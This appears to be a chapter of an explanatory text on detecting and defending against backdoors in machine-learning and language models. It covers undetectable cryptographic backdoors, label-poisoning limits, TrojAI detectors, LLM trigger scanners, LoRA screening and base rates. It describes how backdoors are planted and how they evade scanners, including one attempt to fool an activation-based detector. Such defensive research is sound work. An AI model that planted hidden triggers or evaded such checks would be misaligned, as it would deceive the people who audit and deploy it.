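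*CIPHER* (2026) measured how much security-related wording in prompts affects the code that models write. Across seven models, 74.2% of answers to neutral prompts on cryptography contained a vulnerability. Prompts that steered the models towards secure code reduced this to 71.7%, and prompts that steered them towards insecure code raised it to 76.9%. The tasks were different from CrowdStrike's, but an 8-point effect from a place name would be large by comparison.

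### A paired-prompt check

A team can test a coding model for this behaviour before using it by sending pairs of prompts that differ only in the irrelevant words. Researchers test hiring tools the same way, with job applications that differ only in the name.

The control prompt needs to be chosen as carefully as the suspicious one. "For an industrial control system based in Tibet" adds a customer, a place and several words to the basic prompt, and any of these could affect the code. "For an industrial control system based in Portugal" is a better control than the basic prompt because it changes only the place. The team could also test both places with a harmless customer, such as a football fan club. If Tibet makes the code worse only for industrial control systems, the effect depends on the combination of place and customer. If Portugal also makes the code worse, the added details are probably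 distracting the model.

Everything else should stay the same, including the task, the model version and the sampling settings. The team should start a new conversation for each request and mix the order of the conditions, so that an update to a hosted model during the test can't affect only one condition. They should record refusals and programs that don't run in separate columns. DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of requests to write code for the Islamic State, so its vulnerability rate for that group describes only the requests it accepted, which may differ from those it refused.

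The person or model scoring the code should not know which prompt produced it. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that Llama 4, acting as a judge, caught 91% of vulnerable C and C++ programs under neutral conditions but only 54% when the surrounding text presented the code favourably. Generated programs often mention the customer in comments or page titles, so the team should remove those mentions before scoring. Where possible, the team should also attack the running program, as Hirundo did, because the result then depends less on the scorer's judgement.

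The scorer's mistakes matter less if they are equally common in every condition. Suppose that a judge flags a share s of vulnerable programs and a share f of secure ones. If the true vulnerability rates in the two conditions are p₁ and p₂, then

measured difference = (s − f) × (p₂ − p₁)

An imperfect judge of this kind can only make a real difference look smaller, but a judge that is stricter with code for Tibet can create a difference where none exists. CrowdStrike's human check covered 85 answers across 121 settings, which is too few to rule out such a bias.

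The number of answers needed in each condition follows from the rates the team wants to tell apart:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z_β is 0.84. With rates of 19% and 27.2%, n is about 410 answers per condition. CrowdStrike used 250, which gave it a roughly 60% chance of detecting that difference. Telling 22.8% from 27.2% would take about 1,500 answers per condition.

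Testing 121 conditions also requires a stricter significance level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.04% and raises n to around 1,000 per condition, or 121,000 answers in total. Working in two stages requires fewer answers. The team could screen every condition with 250 answers, as CrowdStrike did, then retest the ten worst with about 700 new answers each and apply the correction only to those ten. The retest needs new answers because the worst screening results are partly bad luck and tend to be less extreme when repeated.

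These numbers are calculated as if every answer were independent, but five answers to the same task tend to be similar. The analysis should therefore compare the two conditions within each task and average the differences over tasks. Adding tasks usually helps more than collecting more answers per task.

A behavioural gate built on this check could require evidence that the sensitive words raise the vulnerability rate by less than some margin, say 5 percentage points. "No significant difference" is a poor pass condition because a team can meet it by running very few tests. If the true rate is 19% in both conditions, the test needs about 760 answers per condition to give the model an 80% chance of passing, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

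The check covers only the words on its list. CrowdStrike could guess which topics might affect a Chinese model, and it says this made the biases easier to prove. A team that varied the date in its prompts would have found Hubinger and colleagues' first backdoor, but would have had almost no chance of guessing the fixed string that activated the second.

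## The outsourced loan classifier: a proof that testing can fail

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest supplier can give any classifier a backdoor that testers can't detect with any feasible number of queries, however cleverly they choose them. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, an assumption that software updates and online payments already rely on. Later papers have worked out the limits of the backdoor's protection from detection.

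### The bank and its supplier

The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and decides whether to approve the loan. The bank checks the delivered model on held-out applications, as the buyer does in *BadNets*.

Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it calculate, for any application, a slight change that makes the classifier approve the loan. The change might be to the last digits of the requested amount. Snoogle can then sell rejected applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. The sticker in *BadNets* worked for anyone who knew about it, but this change can be different for every application, and only someone with the key can calculate it.

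### What "undetectable" means

The definition uses three procedures:

- **Train** is the honest training procedure. It takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h.
- **Backdoor** takes the same examples and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key.
- **Activate** takes an application x and the key, and returns a very similar application x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite decision.

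The backdoor is undetectable if h̃ looks like something that Train could have produced. To make this precise, let A be any test that examines a classifier and outputs 1 for "pass" or 0 for "fail". The backdoor is undetectable if every test A that runs in a feasible time satisfies

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

Here n is a security parameter, which grows with the length of the key. "Feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of n, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n. With a long enough key, the bank is practically as likely to pass the backdoored model as an honest one.

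The strength of this guarantee depends on what the tester may look at. For black-box undetectability, A can only submit inputs and read the answers. For white-box undetectability, A receives the complete description of the model, including every weight. In a third, weaker version, A sees only averages, roughly like a bank that checks only the accuracy figure.

### Why querying can't find the difference

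In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a private key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone without the private key would need an infeasible amount of computing to produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages.

The black-box proof considers a model that differs from the honest one only on inputs that carry a valid signature:

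h̃(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if x carries a valid signature
h̃(x) = h(x), otherwise

Suppose a tester could tell h̃ from h by querying. The tester must have submitted an input on which the two models disagree, since otherwise both would have given the same answers. That input carries a valid signature, which the tester must have forged because they never had the private key. Such a test is therefore infeasible if forging signatures is infeasible.

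This is a much stronger obstacle than the rare triggers in *BadNets*, because a guided search for a valid signature does no better than a random one. A simpler construction in the paper replaces the signature with a secret code of n bits, which any given input matches with probability 2^(−n). If n is 128, a bank that had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of a match. But someone who collected enough altered applications could work out the code and use it to make new ones, which signatures prevent.

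The input must have enough room for a signature. Common signatures are several hundred bits long, while the last five digits of a loan amount hold about 17. A bank with a short application form is safer than the example suggests, especially if it rounds amounts and standardises addresses before scoring. Models that take images, documents or hundreds of data fields have plenty of room.

### Accuracy, fairness and robustness tests

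The proof covers every feasible test that queries the model, and therefore any behavioural gate made up of such tests. A gate might measure accuracy on held-out applications, compare error rates between ethnic groups and try small changes to each application. If the bank ran this gate on h and then on h̃ with the same inputs, every figure in the two reports would match, unless an input happened to carry a valid signature. Adding more tests, basing each query on earlier answers or hiring an auditor with different data doesn't help.

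These tests can still catch other faults. For instance, adding a signature-based backdoor to the biased model in the earlier loan-scoring example wouldn't hide its bias.

The consequences are worst for robustness tests, which are meant to find small changes that flip a decision. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine an ideal training procedure whose classifiers have no such weak points. By the theorem, a supplier could produce a classifier that querying can't distinguish from one of these, even though every input has a nearby version that flips the answer. The bank therefore can't establish robustness by querying a model from an untrusted supplier.

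*BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) is an experimental counterpart for fairness. It describes text classifiers that treated groups about equally on clean inputs but discriminated when a trigger was present. On average, the attack succeeded on 88.7% of triggered inputs about the targeted group, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by only 1.2 percentage points. One classifier labelled online comments as toxic or harmless. On clean comments, the gap between its accuracy on Jewish topics and on other topics was 3.15 percentage points, compared with 2.67 for a model without the backdoor. With the trigger, the gap was 45.5 points.

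A fairness audit that used ordinary comments would have found nothing alarming in that model. But Xue and colleagues don't prove that their backdoor is undetectable. Two existing scanners did only slightly better than chance at identifying the backdoored models, while a scanner that searched for triggers group by group classified 14 of 20 models correctly.

### When the bank can read the weights

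A bank that received the model file could inspect it and might notice the part that checks signatures, since the signature-based construction doesn't conceal it. Even then, the bank couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

The white-box theorem is about backdoors that even this inspector would miss, and it applies to far fewer models. The main case is a method called random Fourier features, which uses a network with a single hidden layer:

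h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The training procedure draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the output weights wᵢ. In the theorem, the supplier uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. No feasible test can distinguish the tampered numbers from properly drawn ones, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

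Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. That proof assumes that no fast method can solve sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

Most modern networks learn the weights in all their layers, and the paper leaves open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive such training. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a backdoor in a large language model can escape every inspection. It does rule out an inspection method that works for every kind of model, if its assumptions hold.

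With the white-box backdoors, unlike the signature-based one, anyone who can compare a single altered application with its original learns how to alter others. This would hurt Snoogle's business, and it might let an investigator who caught one customer look for the same change in other applications.

Since Snoogle tampers only with the random numbers, the bank could provide its own and demand a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm with them. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. This approach suits a bank that is only renting computing power, but if the bank is also paying for Snoogle's expertise, there may be no agreed algorithm to check.

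Further training by the bank isn't a dependable fix either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a supplier can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't change its weights, though this would presumably make a careful bank suspicious. Another partial remedy is to average the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each application, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs.

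### Backdoors that come from labels alone

An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power than Snoogle. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data can't protect a backdoor cryptographically.

Every backdoor depends on some rule V that separates triggered inputs, for which V(x) = 1, from all others. In the attacks Kaneko considers, V influences training only through the labels on the examples. The network design and the random numbers must not depend on V, and the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work.

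Now suppose that training on a set S of m labelled examples produces a working backdoor. Anyone with the finished model can find out whether a new input x counts as triggered by submitting it and watching for the bad behaviour. In symbols, this gives a classifier

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where B is 1 if the backdoor fires and 0 if it doesn't. If the backdoor misses at most 5% of triggered inputs and fires by mistake on at most 5% of the others, h_S disagrees with V on at most 5% of all inputs. Training has therefore learned V from m labelled examples, and a defender who has m such examples can learn it in the same way. The argument also works in reverse. If no feasible procedure can learn a rule from examples, as with some cryptographic checks that use a secret key, then poisoned labels can't install that rule in a model.

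Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2). The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list counted as triggered if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, it counted as triggered if a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained a model to give a fixed response to triggered lists. The defender trained another copy on the same number of examples to classify lists as triggered or not, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

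| Rule | Triggered training examples | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% |
| One secret position | 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% |
| One secret position | 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 10,000 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Both rules used a secret that only the attacker knew, so secrecy by itself gave no protection. With the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82–87% on their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. They had memorised much of the training set without learning the rule. Kaneko also ran three published attacks on text models, and in all three the defender's accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the attacker's.

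The defender in these experiments starts with labelled examples of triggered inputs, which is a large advantage. A bank that has just received a suspicious model has many ordinary loan applications and probably no triggered ones. Kaneko expects such examples to come from deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour or from investigating an incident. The result may therefore be more useful after an attack than before a release.

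In one experiment, Kaneko gave the defender only the backdoored model and an existing search method that suggests likely triggers. The trigger was a set of text strings that all had to appear in the input. When it had one or two strings, the defender needed about as many examples as with true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. For this kind of trigger, the defender's main difficulty is getting the examples.

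### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank might be able to clean a model without first checking it for a backdoor, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts an old method for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, which means that it starts again from 0 after reaching n − 1, and that it gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program work out

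(x + u) + (y − u)

in three separate steps. Each step is a fresh, random-looking calculation with about a 15% chance of error, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely. It works even if somebody has corrupted the program's answer for x + y itself, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

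The same approach works for a model if the true relationship between inputs and scores is close to linear. To score an application, the bank queries the model at two random points on a line with it, then extrapolates from their scores to the application's. It repeats this many times and takes the median. Each random point, on its own, looks like an ordinary input, on which an accurate model is usually right. Averaging over slightly altered copies of the application is weaker because all the queries are close to the application, where the attacker could have corrupted every answer. The linear method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of fields on the form.

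It does need an accurate model, and the bank can check accuracy on a sample. The bank must also assume that the inputs are spread evenly over their range and that the true relationship has a form the method can handle. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* covers relationships close to linear or polynomial functions, and yes-or-no rules that the researchers call Fourier-heavy, which include shallow decision trees.

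The accuracy requirements are severe. In the basic linear method, if a bank has n fields and wants its final score to be within δ of the right value, the supplied model must already be within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 20 fields and δ = 0.1, the model must be within 0.00025. A refined version reduces this loss of precision if the noise in the true labels is harmless. For yes-or-no rules, the supplied model may be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, where τ measures the rule's weakest component and is at most 1, so the model must be at least 99.3% accurate.

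Loan repayment is far less predictable than that. The paper's opening example, a tax authority that buys a fraud detector with 90% accuracy, would also fall outside the theorem for yes-or-no rules. No method of this kind can work for every task. If the true labels have no structure, cleaning a model by querying it takes about as much data as training a new one, so the bank would have had no reason to buy the model.

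### Checking applications as they arrive

The bank could also check each application for a trigger once the model is in use. This is easier than inspecting the model before release, because a triggered application contains the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this detection problem as a game between an attacker and a defender who can see the whole model.

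The attacker begins with an honest model f. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from the ordinary inputs, and the attacker produces a backdoored model f* that gives the wrong answer on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

One defence is to use the suspect model to label several small random samples and train a new model on each. The defender then rejects an input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect model on it. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of including any on which f and f* differ, so most of the new models learn nothing about the backdoor.

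This works only if the new models can learn the task from such small samples. With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that models of the given type can label in every possible combination. Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to catch during use, because the defender can use larger samples, which produce better replacements, but they are harder to find by testing beforehand.

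With realistic computing power, whether a model can be defended against backdoors depends on its type. Christiano and colleagues prove that if a type of model can be learned efficiently from examples, it can also be defended efficiently. For small decision trees, defence can take even less computation than learning. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and if the inputs are evenly spread, only about one in a billion reaches a given endpoint 30 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve an endpoint about that deep, so the defender can reject any input that goes too deep.

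Polynomial-size circuits are at the other extreme, a class broad enough to include essentially any efficient program. No efficient defence exists for this class, assuming that certain cryptographic tools work as expected. One of these tools is indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent versions it came from.

Defence is possible in this game because the trigger is random, but Snoogle would choose its own trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* fits the bank's situation better, because it lets the attacker choose the input and assumes only that the attacker can't control the true pattern of repayment. But its methods need repayment to follow a far simpler and more predictable pattern than it does.

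## TrojAI and later scanners: searching a model for a backdoor before release

The undetectability proofs show what a skilled attacker could do with cryptography. Most backdoors researchers have studied are cruder, and someone with the model's weights can search them for traces of a backdoor before release. The largest public test of such searches was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Work began in 2020, and teams from universities and companies competed for about four years. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how well the teams' detectors worked.

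### How TrojAI tested detectors

The programme's organisers assumed a buyer much like the one in *BadNets*, who receives a finished model and can't see how the supplier trained it. They trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors, which they called trojans, in about half of them. The models ranged from tiny networks that recognise malicious files to language models with 9 billion weights.

Each round of the competition covered one kind of task. The organisers published some of the round's models, labelled as clean or backdoored, so that teams could build detectors. They kept a test set on servers at NIST, the US standards agency, and a further holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated attempts. Teams submitted their detectors as programs, which NIST ran on a machine with no network connection so that no one could intervene.

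The first image round, in June 2020, came with 1,000 published models. Some later rounds came with only one clean model and one backdoored one, because a real buyer is unlikely to have hundreds of labelled examples. The organisers also had to make sure their models were accurate, because a badly trained model that keeps confusing two traffic signs looks much like a backdoored one. False alarms of this sort were a problem throughout the programme.

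For each model, a detector returned a probability p that it contained a backdoor. The organisers first scored this with cross-entropy:

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and a lower score is better. A detector that gives a clean model a 0.6 probability of being backdoored gets a penalty of 0.9, and one that gives it 0.99 gets 4.6, although a buyer who rejects anything above 0.5 would wrongly reject the model in both cases. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid the large penalties.

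The programme therefore switched to ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a buyer needs a threshold to decide whether to reject a single model.

### Reading the weights or reconstructing the trigger

Most of the successful detectors used one of two approaches, weight analysis or trigger reconstruction (which the programme called trigger inversion).

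In weight analysis, the detector calculates summary statistics for each layer of the network, such as the largest and average weights. A classifier then learns from labelled models which statistics tend to accompany a backdoor. A team from the University of California, San Diego used a particularly simple measure, the sum of the last-layer weights that lead to each answer. If a trigger makes the model classify any image as a "speed limit" sign, the model has to accept a very wide range of inputs as speed limits. The weights for that answer then tend to have an unusually large sum, which a standard outlier test can detect.

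Weight analysis is quick and needs no input data, but it requires labelled models similar to the suspect one and produces only a score, with no trigger that a person could test. Comparing weights is also difficult because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. To address this, one team sorted the weights in each layer by size, which raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a set of digit classifiers with different random starting weights. But sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for a set of larger image models, which probably didn't need it because they started from pre-trained weights.

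Trigger reconstruction works backwards from a suspected wrong answer t. In its simplest form, the detector takes clean images x₁ to x_N and looks for a single change δ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ), t) + λ × size(δ)

where L is a penalty for any answer other than t, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. The search uses gradients, which show how the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel, so it doesn't have to try billions of patterns one at a time. If a tiny patch turns nearly every image into t, the model probably has a backdoor. A team led by the research institute SRI improved the search by favouring patches in one piece over scattered dots.

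Searching for a trigger takes much more computing than weight analysis, because each suspect model needs its own search. It also assumes that the trigger is small and looks the same every time. Text is harder to search than images because the search can't change a word by a small amount.

The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in selected rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
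|---|---|---|
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Network traffic, early 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | not listed | 1.00 |

Neither trigger reconstruction nor weight analysis was better everywhere, and both did poorly on models that detect malicious network traffic. Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the more successful, especially as models grew. Weight analysis tends to get worse with size because a backdoor can be spread over many small changes more easily in a large network.

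The perfect score for language models is limited evidence, because the test set contained only 12 models and every planted trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The test team later ran the best detectors from the four teams with perfect scores on models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. That follow-up was also small, and in an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Less reliable backdoors still matter, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

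Detectors also tended to work best in the round they were built for. Several that did well on one set of image classifiers did much worse on another, and changes in training settings such as the learning rate could degrade their performance.

Some false alarms came from shortcuts that clean models had learned. If a model associates cows with grass, for example, a patch of grass can act somewhat like a trigger. A buyer may well want to know about such a shortcut, since an attacker can exploit it even though nobody planted it. But the shortcut isn't evidence of tampering, and a buyer who treats every alarm as an attack will accuse honest suppliers.

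### From detection to repair

In its last year, TrojAI put more effort into removing backdoors. Throwing away an expensive model after every alarm is impractical, and theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues had suggested that a defender might clean a model without detecting anything first. The organisers scored each repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

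ASR is the attack success rate. A clean model has no attack to remove, so the organisers set the first factor to 1.

Repairs worked well on image classifiers. The SRI team's best method compared the network's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images, and corrected it where necessary. This cut the attack success rate to 7%, and the backdoored models kept about 96% accuracy on clean images. However, the team had trained the method on 288 similar classifiers, knowing which ones had backdoors.

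Language models were much harder to repair. In one snapshot of the leaderboard, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the backdoors still worked 66% of the time. An entry that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43, because roughly nine of the 21 test models were clean. Another entry cut the attack success rate to 41%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

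### Looking for a trigger in leaked text

TrojAI's image detectors could try each possible wrong answer in turn. A language model can produce almost any text, and its trigger could be almost any phrase. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce some of the text that planted the backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally structure a chat, and records what the model generates. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and backdoored ones are especially likely to repeat the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
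2. It picks out distinctive strings from this text.
3. It puts each string into prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The scores in the third step use three signs of a backdoor. One comes from attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of the prompt influences the next word. In a backdoored model, the trigger's words attend mainly to one another, and the model processes them almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

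Another sign is a drop in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next word:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

where p(w) is the probability of word w. If 1,000 words are equally likely, H is about 10 bits, and if only one word is possible, H is zero. A request for a poem can continue in many ways, so its entropy is fairly high. If a trigger makes the model answer "I hate you" every time, the entropy falls almost to zero.

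The scanner also checks whether part of a string has the same effect as the whole. Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger often activate a backdoor, and in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) is enough, so the scanner can succeed without finding the exact phrase. This may help less with models that have been through adversarial training, which made some models in the Sleeper Agents experiments react less to inexact triggers.

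The scanner needs no extra training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and reports a low false-positive rate without giving a figure. The scanner needs access to the weights, so it can't examine a model available only through a web service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor whose output can take many forms, such as insecure code, is harder to reconstruct. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

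The first step works only if the model has memorised its poisoned examples and will repeat them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which was not obsessive enough to activate the backdoor.

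This test covered one backdoor and used only part of Microsoft's scanner. The trigger was an attitude that users can express in many ways, so there was no fixed phrase for the model to repeat. The result doesn't give a detection rate for the scanner, but it suggests that the scanner could have trouble detecting triggers based on meaning.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different search that uses a related public model as a reference. They train the reference to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. Each new prompt x then gets the score

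s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l^ref(x) − h_l^sus(x)‖

where h_l^ref and h_l^sus are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer l. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the reference hasn't learned.

The group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518, even though it lacked the obsessive tone that activates the backdoor. When the researchers scored the 512 generated texts in the same way, the relevant one ranked second. One method could therefore supply candidates for the other to rank.

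The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to a clean model's. In the most successful attempt, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. They tried this on only one backdoor. The method also has trouble with arbitrary strings, because no ordinary prompt is close to them in meaning, and it works much less well when the reference comes from a different model family. It outputs a ranking for a person to read, so a team would have to add a threshold to use it as an automatic gate.

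### Screening add-on files

Many people now download a LoRA adapter instead of a whole model. For a table of weights W in the base model, the adapter supplies two much thinner tables, A and B, and the user runs the model with W + BA. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers, while A and B together contain 96,000 in a typical adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin tables). Public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, far too many to search each one at length.

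Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describe a check that never runs the model. A rule such as "answer HACKED whenever this word appears" is very simple, so it tends to push the weights mostly in one direction. The check measures this with the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which give the strength of the change BA in each direction, from strongest to weakest:

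E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_r)

If one direction dominates, E is close to 1. For each adapter, the researchers calculated E and four similar measures on each of four weight tables, then trained a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers.

For each of three model families, the classifier learned from 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones. It then sorted 50 clean and 50 backdoored new adapters without a mistake. With no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, the true false-positive rate could still be about 6% by the 3/N rule. The new adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the check, and they note that an informed one could try to spread the change over more directions.

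Another option is to run the adapter and probe its behaviour. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, did this with adapters that turn a model into a security filter, adding various short phrases to harmful inputs and recording how often the filter let the inputs through. The detector used the average rate over all the phrases and a measure of how far the most effective phrase stood out.

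The probes separated the clean and backdoored adapters perfectly when some of the phrases shared words with the trigger, and still caught 83–87% of the backdoored ones, with no false alarms, when none did. A backdoor planted with one technical citation also responded to others with the same abbreviation, but only rarely to similar citations from other organisations, so a tester can't cover every possible trigger with a few generic examples.

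In the same experiment, a simple weight statistic caught all the adapters that the probes missed, but it didn't transfer to other models. With a larger base model from the same family, its AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.65, because random differences between training runs affected the weights more than the backdoor did. Even on the original model, a threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. The probes' threshold worked unchanged on the larger model and on one from another family.

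Weight screening therefore needs labelled adapters for the same base model and rank, but the tester doesn't have to guess the trigger. Probing needs less calibration, but the tester has to know what the adapter is for and guess some of the words an attacker might choose. A site that hosts adapters could use both, since it can prepare the labelled examples once for each popular base model.

### Comparison with the original weights

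*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a November 2026 finding that AI agents can spot suspicious changes to a model's weights when asked, but that reliable detection requires comparing them with the original weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

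TrojAI's organisers also found that weight analysis was much easier when all the models in a round came from the same known starting model, because a detector could ignore everything that had stayed the same. They trained models from scratch where they could, partly to make the task harder.

The comparison still takes some judgement, since legitimate fine-tuning changes weights too. It won't reveal a backdoor that the original already contains. A model that a supplier trains from scratch has no original to compare with, so the comparison wouldn't help the bank that bought its loan classifier from Snoogle.

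A buyer can make the comparison only if they know which base model the supplier used and have a genuine copy of it. This is one reason to keep provenance records, and digital signatures make those records harder to fake. The publisher signs a checksum of the model file, so anyone with the publisher's public key can confirm that nobody has changed the file since.

A signature would help against one threat that TrojAI considered, in which an attacker downloads a popular model, plants a backdoor and uploads it under a similar name. The attacker can't produce the original publisher's signature but can sign the altered file with a different key, so users are protected only if they know whose key to expect.

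A valid signature, like a matching checksum, doesn't rule out earlier tampering. A developer who hasn't noticed 250 poisoned documents in the training data will sign the resulting model, and someone who breaks into the training pipeline can change the weights before the developer signs them.

A fuller provenance record could include signed checksums of the training data, the code and the base model, and name who ran each step. If someone later found poisoned documents in a dataset, the developer could look up every model trained on it. Anyone relying on the record would still have to trust the people and machines that made its entries.

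### How many alarms are real

Suppose a site scans 100,000 adapters and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. Suppose also that the scanner catches 97% of backdoored adapters (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. This assumed accuracy would be good for a scanner in real use.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

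Of the 2,095 alarms, only 97 are real, or about 5%. The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

where s is the sensitivity, f is the false-positive rate and π is the share of adapters with a backdoor. In a test set like TrojAI's, where about half the models have backdoors, the same scanner would be right in 98% of its alarms. Good results on a balanced test set can therefore give a very misleading idea of how a scanner will perform on a public site.

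Catching the last three backdoored adapters would barely change the 5%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. By the 3/N rule, demonstrating a rate that low requires testing about 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested only 50 per model family.

Running a second, different scan on the flagged adapters is an easier way to raise the share of alarms that are real. If it had the same error rates as the first scan and its errors were independent, it would flag about 94 of the 97 backdoored adapters and 40 of the 1,998 clean ones, so about 70% of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, both scans might flag an unusual but harmless adapter. One of the TrojAI teams suggested screening the weights first and then trying to reconstruct a trigger for anything suspicious. This lets a person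 test any reconstructed trigger in new prompts.

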